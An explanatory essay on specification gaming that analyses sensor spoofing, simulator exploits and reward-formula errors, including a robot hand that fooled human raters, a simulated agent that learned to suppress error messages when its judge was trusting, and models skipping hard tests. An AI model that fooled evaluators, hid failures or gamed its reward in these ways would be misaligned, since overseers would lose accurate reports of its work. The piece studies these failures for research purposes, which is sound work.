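# Fooled Sensors and Simulator Exploits: What They Show About What a Trained Agent Tracks

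## How can a measured outcome differ from the actual one?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions. It may steer a figure in a simulation, control a robot or write software. Engineers rarely write an agent's behaviour by hand. Instead, they choose a score, let a training procedure try many behaviours, and keep those that score well. Sometimes a behaviour scores well without producing the result the engineers wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand that hovered between an object and the camera, so that it looked to its human judge as if it were grasping the object. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes creatures, evolved by the researcher Karl Sims in the 1990s, that shot through simulated water by exploiting errors in the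 program's arithmetic for fast motion.

The hand is an example of sensor spoofing, which is behaviour that makes a sensor or observer report something that did not happen, or miss something that did. The swimmers are an example of a simulator exploit, which is behaviour that scores well because of an error or simplification in the simulated physics. Both bear on the question of what a trained agent's behaviour tracks. It could be the real result, the sensor's reading, the judge's opinion, the reward, or none of these.

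### Training by score

Many of the agents in these stories are trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent uses a policy to choose actions based on what it observes. The policy is now usually a neural network with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. As the agent acts, a program or person supplies a reward, which is a single number. In each update, the training algorithm changes the parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely in similar situations. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) define the quantity that training should increase in the standard way, as the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

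The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy, but the policy need not receive the reward as an input. Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to handle toy bricks. Their policy took in the angles and velocities of the joints, the position and orientation of two bricks, and the distances from the bricks to the fingertips. The reward was not among these inputs.

Evolutionary search achieves a similar result by breeding designs. A program copies candidate designs, makes random changes to the copies, scores each one, and breeds the next generation mainly from those that scored best. The formula for the score is called the fitness function. Lehman and colleagues suggest that for a legged robot, it might be the distance the robot walks before it falls. The program scores each design as a whole and doesn't determine which movement produced the score.

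Under either method, a result in the world reaches the policy only through a chain of intermediate steps:

1. the actual outcome, meaning the state of affairs the designers wanted, such as a brick held in the gripper;
2. a reading of it: a camera image, a contact signal, or a value that a program takes from the simulator's memory;
3. a judgement or computed score, which may come from a person, a formula, or a reward model (a learned model that predicts how a human would judge the behaviour);
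4. the reward number, or in evolution the fitness score;
5. the change to the policy, by update or by selection.

The measured outcome is whatever the sensor, judge or program reports about the actual one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction between the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, and the observed reward, which the agent receives. Training uses only the observed reward. The difference matters only if the two rewards disagree in some situation the agent meets.

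Something as simple as a lamp can make the temperature a thermostat measures differ from the temperature of the room. Suppose someone sets an air conditioner to hold a room at 23 degrees and puts a lamp beside the thermostat. The room is at 22 degrees, but the lamp warms the sensor to 27. The thermostat correctly determines that 27 is above 23 and switches on the cooling, which chills a room that was already cool enough. A technician who tested the comparison, the switch and the compressor would find no fault, because the only problem is that the sensor is warmer than the air in the room.

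The thermostat does not learn, and a person put the lamp there. A heating controller that does learn might be rewarded for every minute the reading stands at 23 degrees, and have a motor that happens to move the lamp. On a cold day, it could raise the reading by heating the room or by sliding the lamp closer. If it slides the lamp during trial and error, and this works faster than heating the room, the training updates will make lamp-sliding more common. This would happen even if the controller had no concept of a lamp, a sensor or deception, because the updates depend only on which actions preceded the reward.

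### Two breaks, and a third thing that resembles them

In sensor spoofing, the sensor's report misrepresents the agent's world. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) studies a simple case, a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The reward imitates a cheap automatic sensor by counting the cells that do not read as dirty, while a separate tally counts only the dirt that reaches the bin. The agent can carry each load to the bin or conceal it, which is easier, and the reward is the same either way.

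That board exists only in a computer, as did the room in which the robot hand hovered, so the presence of a simulation does not make something a simulator exploit. In the hand's simulated world, the fingers had not closed on the object, but the picture made it look as if they had. The readings for Sims's swimmers were accurate. The creatures did cross the simulated water at the recorded speed, but that water did not behave like real water. In a simulator exploit, then, the agent's world misrepresents the physical world it stands for, so the error occurs before the chain starts. Lehman and colleagues note that physics simulations "rarely mimic the real world exactly" and that evolution sometimes amplifies the small flaws. Krakovna and colleagues call the underlying problem "a failure of abstraction", meaning that the designers assumed something false about the physics.

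One way to tell a fooled sensor from a simulator exploit is to ask which repair would stop the behaviour from being rewarded. If a perfect sensor could register hidden dirt, an agent would gain nothing by hiding it. A perfect speedometer would not change the swimmers' reward, because their speed was already measured correctly; the simulator's physics would have to be fixed. The test also shows that the label depends on what the designers wanted. If they only want a high score in a video game, the game doesn't represent anything else, and a bug is just another part of it. Krakovna and colleagues accept this for research that uses games only to compare learning algorithms, where a loophole is as good a solution as any other.

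Many training failures involve neither break. The best-known example comes from Popov and colleagues, whose simulated arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Rewarding only a finished stack failed because random movement hardly ever produces one, so they rewarded partial progress too. The arm earned 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it, and 1 for completing the stack. The program had no direct test for a grasp. In the published version, it treated a brick as grasped once it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which, according to the paper, "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

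While Popov and colleagues were still designing these rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick over. They say that the grasping reward had used "the wrong reference point on the brick". Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. Flipping the brick therefore earned the reward, and it was much easier than lifting and stacking.

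The fault here lay at the third step of the chain, in the formula that turned true readings into a score. The program took the brick's position straight from the simulator and computed the height of the bottom face correctly. The result did not depend on a physics error, since a real brick turned upside down also has its underside in the air. The policy also had the brick's orientation among its inputs. A better camera or simulator would therefore not have helped. Krakovna and colleagues sketch a fuller description of success, which would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, writing that an agent can collect unintended reward by reaching states that the reward function overvalues, without disturbing the information that the function receives.

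Badly chosen scores are still common. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons on training language models, describes models that are rewarded partly for a correct answer and partly for putting the answer in the required format. The format reward measures format accurately, but when the problems are too hard, it climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero.

The boundary between the two categories can blur. Someone could say that the cleaning board's score was for cells that look clean, and that the sensor measured this correctly. Any fooled sensor can be redescribed this way, as an accurate measurement of the wrong thing. The categories are still useful because the problems need different fixes. Accurate readings would solve the concealed dirt problem without changing the formula, but the Lego brick readings were already accurate, so there the formula has to change.

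### Three senses of "track"

The claim that the arm's goal was a high bottom face could mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that training favoured the quantity, meaning that it reinforced or selected increases in the quantity, whether or not the agent represents it. This is plainly true of the height of the brick's bottom face. It is also true of anything else that increased with that height during training, such as how squarely the brick's studs pointed at the table.

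A stronger claim is that behaviour follows the quantity, so that the policy keeps it high without further training when circumstances change. Testing this requires a frozen policy, one whose training has stopped, and a situation in which quantities that used to rise together no longer do. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) created such a situation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple platform game called CoinRun. During training, the agent received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so training favoured getting the coin and reaching the end equally. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

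The coin still had a little influence on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. The outcome also depended heavily on what varied during training. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

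The strongest claim is that the agent aims at the quantity, which means it represents the quantity and chooses its actions to bring it about. Supporting this claim requires evidence about the agent's internal states, or at least its beliefs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of beliefs by training two copies of a language model on different invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader (the program that scores the model's work) rewards a compact way of writing loops in code, while another party, such as the user, prefers the ordinary way. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader rewards, that belief is influencing what it does. Across snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, the gap between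 the copies' behavior tended to widen as reinforcement learning went on.

The idea also applies to systems that don't use language. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They found plans encoded in the network's internal activity, and altering those plans changed the agent's behaviour.

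Evidence that training favoured a quantity is far from enough to show that the agent cares about it. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the basic reason. Suppose an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things, and the scores don't show which of these, if any, the agent has come to care about. Turner cites evolution as a precedent, since it selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it.

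The argument shows that high reward is poor evidence that an agent aims at reward, but it doesn't rule out that some agents do. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that an agent that wants reward can earn as much of it in training as one that cooperates for the sake of a distant goal. An agent with a collection of narrow habits may earn as much too. These agents could behave very differently later. Højmark and colleagues give an example of such a habit, in which a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped may earn reward by doing so without ever reasoning about reward.

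Even a good test of a frozen policy leaves doubt about what the agent is aiming for. The CoinRun agent might represent the end of the level and head for it, or it might just press right whenever the way is clear. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal criterion by which behaviour is goal-directed if the agent's path is more probable under a policy that optimises some reward than under one that optimises nothing. They concede that one natural version of the calculation is intractable in practice, and they carry it out explicitly only in a small gridworld. The criterion also applies only to behaviour, so an agent that just presses right whenever the way is clear could satisfy it.

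There is even less evidence about the Lego arm. Its designers noticed that it was flipping the brick and corrected the reward. Their paper reports no trial in which the flipping policy, once training had stopped, was given a brick whose underside could be raised in some other way. The published record therefore shows only that training favoured the height of the bottom face.

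## What did the robot hand that only seemed to grasp show?

The simulated arm learned to flip its brick from a reward formula that people wrote by hand. The robot hand that hovered in front of an object came from an attempt to avoid such formulas. In June 2017, the AI company OpenAI and researchers at DeepMind announced a method that trains agents on people's choices between short videos. The announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, is the primary source for the hand and covers it in a few sentences and an animation.

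OpenAI wrote that in some domains the method can lead agents to adopt policies that "trick the evaluators". In its example, a robot had the task of picking things up, but it merely placed its manipulator, the gripping end of the arm, in the camera's line of sight to the object, which looked like a grasp on the video. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the human raters to estimate depth, and reported that this had addressed the problem.

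No published figures show how many training runs ended this way, how often raters were fooled, or how often the hand really held the object before and after the repair. The animation is also limited evidence, because it already includes the white lines and so doesn't show the view that misled the raters.

The technical paper on the method, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), does not mention the hand. It tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged body hop forwards, and on seven Atari video games. None of the tasks involves grasping. Later writers have still cited the paper for the hand. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) does so, and adds that the object was a ball and that the hand "had never actually touched" it. Neither detail is in OpenAI's text. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna,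 Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case in a collection of 26 anecdotes and says that accounts of this sort mostly circulate as "informal cautionary tales".

### How choices between clips become a reward

The training method itself is well documented. It works as follows:

1. The policy acts in the simulation, and a program records what happens.
2. The program picks two clips, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell".
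3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its behaviour scores higher on the reward model.

The steps run side by side. Each change in the policy supplies fresh clips, and each new batch of choices revises the reward model.

The reward model assigns a number to every moment of behaviour, based on the observation and the action at that moment. Adding up these numbers over a clip gives the clip a score, R. The model then predicts that a person will prefer clip A to clip B with probability

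P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))).

The predicted chance that a person prefers one clip to the other depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If the clip leads by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by 3, the chance is 95%. Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also allow for a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Whether the hand holds anything affects this calculation only by affecting what people choose.

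The method takes little human time because the reward model replaces the person's judgment almost everywhere. To teach a simulated robot a backflip, OpenAI needed about 900 choices and less than an hour of someone's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. A mistake that raters make consistently therefore affects a lot of behaviour that nobody watches. Reward models can also make errors of their own, as happened in Pong, but no such error is needed to explain the hand's behaviour, because a model that predicted the raters perfectly would also have rewarded the false grasp.

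The person and the two networks also receive different information. The person watches a video. In the robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, the policy and the reward model receive a list of numbers, such as positions and velocities. In the Atari games, both networks receive screen images, but the experimenters blacked out the score so that the policy could not read its reward off the screen.

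No source states what the grasping policy observed. If its inputs resembled those of the other simulated robots, it received no images of the scene and had no way to perceive the camera, which was a fixed part of its training. The reward model could still have learned that hand positions on the line from the camera to the object tend to win comparisons, and the policy could have learned to move the hand there. Neither network would have needed to represent a camera or a viewer. If the policy did receive images from the raters' camera, it could have learned something about how the scene looks.

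The technical paper's instructions to raters show how such a mistake can get past careful people. They tell raters to judge only events they "actually witness in the clip". They give a rule even when something is out of sight. If one pendulum has swung off the screen, a visible pendulum that is still up counts as better. Raters who know they cannot see enough can answer "can't tell", and the program then leaves the pair out of the training data. Assuming the grasping task used the same options, the false grasp could affect training only when raters did not realise that anything was missing. A flat picture of a hand in front of an object looks complete because, without depth cues, it gives little sign of what it leaves out.

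### Three episodes compared

The table compares a real grasp, a plain miss and the false grasp. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the reward equals the reward model's output.

| Episode | Object held? | Image | Rater's verdict | Reward-model output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real grasp | Yes | Hand over object, no visible gap | Grasped | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Plain miss | No | Clear gap between hand and object | Not grasped | 0.1 | 0.1 |
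| Hand in front of object | No | Hand over object, no visible gap | Grasped | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The false grasp matches the miss in the column for whether the hand holds the object, but it matches the real grasp in every column to the right. The mismatch arises between the object and its image, and every step after the image works as it should. The rater gives a sensible verdict on the picture, the reward model predicts that verdict, and the training algorithm increases the reward. The thermostat beside the lamp likewise compared its two temperatures correctly.

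Training therefore favoured the look of a grasp, the rater's approval, the model's output and the reward all at once. It also favoured positioning the hand on the line between the camera and the object, which has no column in the table. The learned behaviour might have been tracking any of these candidate targets, and a record of successful false grasps cannot separate them because they rose together.

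### The return as it looks to a human

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of training on feedback from people who see only part of what happens. It briefly mentions the hand as a case where evaluators misinterpreted the movement.

Let s stand for everything that happens in an episode, and let G(s) be its true return, the total reward it deserves. The person sees only o(s), the observable part. From this the person forms a belief B(s′ | o(s)), which is the probability that the episode was really s′. The return as it looks to the person is the average over these possibilities:

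G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′), summed over all episodes s′.

Two episodes that look identical get the same G_obs, whatever happened in them. A policy π's true performance, J(π), and apparent performance, J_obs(π), are averages over the episodes it produces. Lang and colleagues prove that, with deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons, a policy that maximises J_obs is optimal by the standard of ordinary training from human feedback.

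An episode's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. Its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it does not. E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are a policy's average overestimation and underestimation errors. A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy, if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher. It shows *overjustification* if its E⁻ and its true performance J are both lower, which means it gives up true performance to reduce underestimation. For example, a robot might waste most of its time holding objects up to the camera.

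The main theorem assumes that the policy can observe the complete state of its world, that what happens fully determines what the person sees, and that the person's choices follow the logistic formula, with G_obs in place of the true return and a weight for how consistently the person chooses. Under these assumptions, a policy that looks best but is not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is truly best but does not look best.

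The result follows from the definitions. For any policy, J_obs − J equals E⁺ − E⁻. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to the hand. A held object counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Suppose an honest attempt to grasp succeeds 30% of the time, and raters always judge it correctly. The false grasp never succeeds, but raters believe it 80% of the time. Then suppose depth lines cut that 80% to 10%.

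| Policy | True performance J | Apparent performance J_obs | Overestimation E⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| False grasp, no depth lines | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| False grasp, with depth lines | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Without the lines, training favors the false grasp over honest attempts by 0.8 to 0.3, which is deceptive inflation by the definition above. Adding the lines reverses this, and training favors honest attempts by 0.3 to 0.1. The raters still make mistakes, but too few to make the false grasp the better strategy.

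The raters in this example value a clip of a real success at 1 and a clip of the false grasp at only 0.8. The false grasp still wins because the policy can produce it every time, while most of its real attempts fail. The two would earn equal reward if the raters' belief in the false grasp were 30%, the same as the success rate of real attempts. If the hand could grasp properly 90% of the time, the same raters would train it to grasp, even with no lines in the scene. Whether false grasping takes over therefore depends on the hand's skill as well as on how well the raters can detect a false grasp.

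Lang and colleagues observed a switch like this in a small simulation. Their agent installs software and can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. A simulated judge who sees no error message assigns some probability to the agent having hidden a failure. With the same agent and learning procedure, the learned policy hid errors when the judge was trusting but left them visible when the judge was suspicious enough. The change came exactly where the theory predicted.

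Real raters fit the theory only roughly. People do not calculate expected returns over complete histories, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge, and are more likely to form beliefs about a few features of a scene. The modeled rater's beliefs also do not depend on which policy is acting. A rater who knew that this hand always hovers, and reasoned perfectly, would give it no credit, and J_obs would equal J.

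### Was it deception?

Deceptive inflation is defined by averages and requires nothing of the agent's beliefs or aims, so a policy of one fixed movement could satisfy it. Lang and colleagues took the underlying idea from Park and colleagues, who define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Park and colleagues deliberately leave out intent. They argue that it is unclear whether AI systems have beliefs and desires at all, and that someone assessing risk needs to know whether a system regularly misleads people, whatever is going on inside it. They count the hand's behavior as deception, but say it arose from the structure of the training, without the AI being "explicitly aware of the human evaluator".

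Biologists can likewise call the wasp-like stripes of a harmless hoverfly deceptive without supposing that the fly intends anything. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its formal definition of deception on signalling theory from the study of animals.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard for deception. They say an agent deceives only if it misleads another while "privately maintaining an accurate representation of the true state of affairs". Where an experiment cannot establish both, they advise caution in using words for mental states. They are writing about claims that language models scheme against their developers and do not discuss the robot hand, but their objections also apply to it.

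They compare that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Enthusiastic researchers collected anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that trainers had been prompting Nim without knowing it, and he raised the possibility that the animals signed more or less at random until they got food or tickling. Nobody had ruled this out, because the anecdotes fit either explanation. Similarly, the robot hand may simply have learned to go to a place where reward was high.

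The strength of the objection depends on what the anecdote is used to support. A single case can refute a general claim, and the hand refutes the idea that behaviour which looks right to attentive people must be right. It is weaker support even for Park and colleagues' intent-free definition, which requires a systematic pattern, because OpenAI published no rates. As for the stricter standard, the policy may have received the exact positions of the hand and object, and so accurate information about the gap between them. But receiving those positions is different from representing that the object is not in the hand, and different again from representing that someone believes it is. Nobody reports having looked for either representation. For the same reason, the statement that the AI was unaware of its evaluator is a reasonable but untested inference from how such training works.

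Summerfield and colleagues also ask for control conditions, and more recent work does better at providing them. *CriticHack* (2026) trained simulated robot policies on a drawer task, with rewards from Robometer, a learned model that scores behaviour visually. Successes increased, but so did failures in which the policy acted on the wrong object. In the control condition, the reward came from the simulator's own record of task completion. Those policies' success rose at least as much, while their wrong-object failures stayed level. The difference in such failures was 9.2 percentage points, and because the task, layout and training algorithm were the same, the reward must have caused it. A comparable control for the hand would have trained a second policy on whether the simulated fingers really held the object. If that policy had also hovered, the camera would not have been the cause. The control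 supports a causal claim about the reward, but it doesn't help settle the question of intent.

### What the white lines changed

If the hand stopped hovering once the repair let the raters see depth, perhaps the agent had been pursuing their approval all along.

The inference fails because the lines affected the training signal. They changed what raters could see and therefore what they chose, which changed the reward model's output and then the updates to the policy. Suppose three policies had all learned to hover. One moves its hand to a certain region of space. Another represents how the scene looks from the camera and tries to make it look like a grasp. The third represents the rater's approval and tries to win it. When raters stop approving of hovering, training weakens it in all three policies and strengthens whatever now earns reward. If the policies can learn to grasp the object,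 all three could end up doing so. OpenAI also does not report whether it kept training the old policy or started again from scratch. If it started again, the new policy would carry no trace of what the old one had aimed at.

The same holds for more thorough repairs. *QT-Opt* (2018), a system that trained a robot arm to pick objects out of a bin, kept the arm from blocking the camera's view. After each attempt, the arm moved out of the picture and the camera took an image, then took another after the arm tried to drop whatever it was holding into the bin. If the two images differed enough, the program recorded a successful grasp and gave a reward of 1. Of 28 recorded failures by one trained policy, 3 were real grasps that the image test had missed, possibly because it can overlook small objects. The measured outcome still differed from the actual one, but these errors did not reward the arm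 for faking a grasp. The researchers examined only recorded failures, so their check could not have found a false success.

A policy trained under such a rule is never rewarded for a false grasp that blocks the view, and its good behaviour is equally consistent with a wish for approval and a habit of closing the fingers. Someone would have had to stop training the 2017 hand and then move the camera to learn what it was tracking.

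## How do agents exploit errors in a physics simulator?

The raters who trained the robot hand saw a misleading picture, but Karl Sims's swimming creatures were judged by a program instead of raters. It put each creature in simulated water for about ten seconds, calculated how fast the creature's centre of mass had travelled, and let roughly the fastest fifth of the population breed. The program recorded the speeds correctly, so the error was in the simulator's rules for turning the creatures' movements into speed.

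A physics simulator computes motion in small time steps. At each step, it adds up the forces on each part of a body and uses the total to update that part's velocity and position. Errors can arise in how it updates motion between steps, handles contact between bodies, or calculates forces. Lehman and colleagues collected examples of all three.

### Energy from the time step

Sims's simulator at first used the explicit Euler method, which holds velocity and acceleration at their starting values throughout each time step. According to Lehman and colleagues, this worked well for typical motion, but errors could accumulate when motion was faster. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the errors gave them free energy.

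A weight on a spring shows where such energy comes from. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting position, v its velocity, and ω its natural frequency in radians per second, where one full cycle is about 6.3 radians. The spring accelerates the weight by −ω²x. One Euler step of length Δt gives new values

x′ = x + vΔt

v′ = v − ω²xΔt.

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½v² + ½ω²x². A real spring without friction keeps this constant. Putting the new values into the formula gives

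E′ = ½(v − ω²xΔt)² + ½ω²(x + vΔt)² = (1 + ω²Δt²)E.

Multiplying out the brackets cancels the terms containing xv, and the remaining terms can only add energy, whichever way the weight is moving. A graph of ωx against v shows the same result. The true motion is a circle whose radius depends on the energy, and an Euler step follows the tangent instead of the curve, so it always lands outside the circle.

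The table shows the result for steps of 0.01 seconds. The figures illustrate the method and are not taken from Sims's simulator.

| Natural frequency ω | Cycles per second | Energy gain per step | Energy after 100 steps (1 second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.01% | 1.01 times the original |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1% | 2.7 times |
| 50 | 8 | 25% | 4.9 billion times |

A programmer who tested only slow movements could easily miss the problem. The formula may also explain why small body parts were useful. The natural frequency of a part is √(k/m), where k is the stiffness of whatever holds it and m is its mass, so a part with a hundredth of the mass oscillates ten times as fast. The creatures differed from free springs because simulated muscles drove their joints and the water slowed them down. This presumably kept the gain far below the value in the last row of the table.

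Halving the step to 0.005 seconds slows the growth, but at ω = 50 the energy still multiplies by about 180,000 in one second. Swapping the order of the calculation works much better. If the program updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to move the weight, the energy at ω = 50 fluctuates within a factor of about 1.7, even with the original step. Sims's finished system used a more accurate method that estimated its own error and adjusted the step to suit. It then evolved creatures that paddled with flippers, wagged their tails, or wound through the water like snakes.

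### Energy from the floor

When Sims selected creatures for jumping, some creatures exploited an error in the collision code. They knocked the corners of two of their own parts together in a certain way, which threw them into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare them to "impossibly-strong grasshoppers".

A later project shows more clearly how contact can supply energy. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved soft robots made of small cubes called voxels. Some voxels swelled and shrank at a fixed rhythm, like muscle, and others were passive tissue, either soft or stiff. A robot's fitness was the distance its centre of mass moved in ten cycles.

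Lehman and colleagues describe a simulator that saved computing time by using a longer time step for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures evolved that had only a few cells. With the longer step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed the cells out, and the repeated pushes made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

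The simulator's floor behaves like a spring. In *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*, Hiller and Lipson (2012) gave the floor the same stiffness as whichever voxel was touching it, because a perfectly hard floor would have required extremely short time steps. They accepted that this allowed "significant floor penetration in some cases" because the behaviour still looked about right.

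A spring compressed by a distance x stores energy of ½kx². A body landing on a real springy surface supplies that energy by slowing down as it sinks in, and gets at most the same amount back as it rises. In the simulator, a body that crosses the surface and reaches depth x within a single step has not slowed down at all, but the spring still pushes it out, giving it energy it never supplied.

Suppose a voxel weighing 1 gram reaches the floor at 1 metre per second, and the floor's stiffness is 10 newtons per metre. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out gravity and damping.

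- The voxel's energy of motion is ½ × 0.001 × 1² = 0.0005 joules.
- With a step of 0.01 seconds, it travels 1 centimetre into the floor before any force acts on it.
- The floor spring now holds ½ × 10 × 0.01² = 0.0005 joules, which nothing has paid for.
- If the program computes the rebound accurately, the voxel leaves with 0.001 joules, twice what it had, at about 1.4 metres per second.

With a step of 0.001 seconds, the voxel would sink only 1 millimetre and gain 1% instead of 100%. A step ten times as long therefore gives a hundred times as much free energy. The gain as a share of the voxel's original energy is (k/m)Δt², the same as the ω²Δt² in the Euler calculation. Both gains occur because the program uses an out-of-date force for the whole step.

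Hiller and Lipson's program updates velocity before position, so the runaway growth in the table would not occur in a spring that stays attached. But contact with the floor is temporary, and the energy a body gains as it presses into the floor is not necessarily lost as it rebounds.

The record of this case is incomplete. Hiller and Lipson base the time step on the fastest-vibrating connection between two voxels, and their rule does not include the number of voxels. The evolution experiments may have used a modified version, or the anecdote may simplify what happened. Cheney and colleagues do not report the exploit in their 2013 paper. According to the 2018 collection, which shares several authors with that paper, the repair added damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size, and changed how the time step was calculated. The robots in the 2013 paper gallop, hop and crawl like inchworms,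 so they probably evolved after the repair, though neither paper gives the order of events.

The simulator had passed reasonable tests. In one, a thin beam bent by 0.822 millimetres, where standard theory predicts 0.823. But a beam test is little evidence of how accurately the simulator handles a tiny body bouncing on the floor, and evolution is very good at finding untested cases. Each of Cheney and colleagues' experimental conditions had 35 runs of 1,000 generations, with 30 robots in each generation, which is about a million evaluations per condition. If even a few of the bodies gain energy from a simulator error, selection will produce more like them.

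Agents trained by reinforcement learning can also find such faults. In hide-and-seek experiments that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2019, the seekers earned reward when they could see a hider. They learned to use a ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because an agent could move itself whether or not it was standing on the ground, and a box it was gripping moved with it. The researchers left this quirk in place, and the hiders learned to lock the boxes before the seekers could reach them. Some hiders also took a box and ran away with it indefinitely, until the researchers penalised agents for leaving the play area.

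### A perfect landing

It is less clear what happened in Robert Feldt's simulation of aircraft brakes. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a task in which an aircraft landing on a runway catches a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a small evolved program sets the brake pressure for every 10 metres of cable. The program's basic inputs are the length of cable run out and the drum's rotation speed. It must stop the aircraft within 335 metres without putting more than 360 kilonewtons of force on the cable or slowing the pilot by more than 2.8 g. Failures add penalties, and a perfect program scores zero.

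According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected a good solution to take many generations, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The programs were creating a force too large for the computer to store, so the stored value overflowed to zero. The simulator then recorded no strain on the aircraft, cable or pilot.

Feldt co-wrote that account, but he had given a different one sixteen years earlier in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (Feldt, 2002). In that version, the programs returned "not-a-number", a special value computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. When they did this at a certain point, the simulator reached its goal "in a non-realistic way without expending any energy". Feldt didn't mention an enormous force or a zero.

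The earlier version is closer to the event and fits the software better. The simulator in the 1998 experiment was written in Java, and the programs could use floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for decimals. In Java, a floating-point number that gets too large becomes infinity, not zero, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives not-a-number. Perhaps an enormous force did start the trouble and the later account is wrong about how it ended, but neither source reports this. Not-a-number could escape a penalty because any test of whether it is greater than 360 comes out false, so a program checking for excessive force would find none.

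Feldt fixed the fault, checked the simulator for similar ones, and restarted the experiment. Feldt published the results in a 1998 paper, after testing 80 evolved programs on 10,000 landings each. The best program failed on 392 landings, and the average program failed on about 1,300. Feldt warned in the paper that the software used to evaluate the programs was "a single point of failure", since every program depended on it.

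William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find something like a buckyball, the hollow cage of 60 atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. Lehman and colleagues report that evolution put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but evolution found another arrangement with very low energy that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

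The anecdote doesn't give the formula, but counting pairs of atoms shows why stacking them could score so well. In a buckyball, each of the 60 atoms is bonded to three others, which makes 90 bonded pairs. Sixty atoms at one point form 1,770 pairs at zero distance. If the model wrongly assigns a low energy to atoms that close together, each of those pairs lowers the total. Real atoms repel each other strongly at short range, but a model that describes this repulsion well at ordinary distances can still give nonsense at zero, where nobody expected to use it.

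### Which outcome was the actual one?

The twitching swimmers fully met the goal of crossing the simulated water quickly. They failed only because Sims also wanted them to swim in a physically possible way. "Actual outcome" can therefore mean either what happened in the simulation or what would happen in the physical world it represents.

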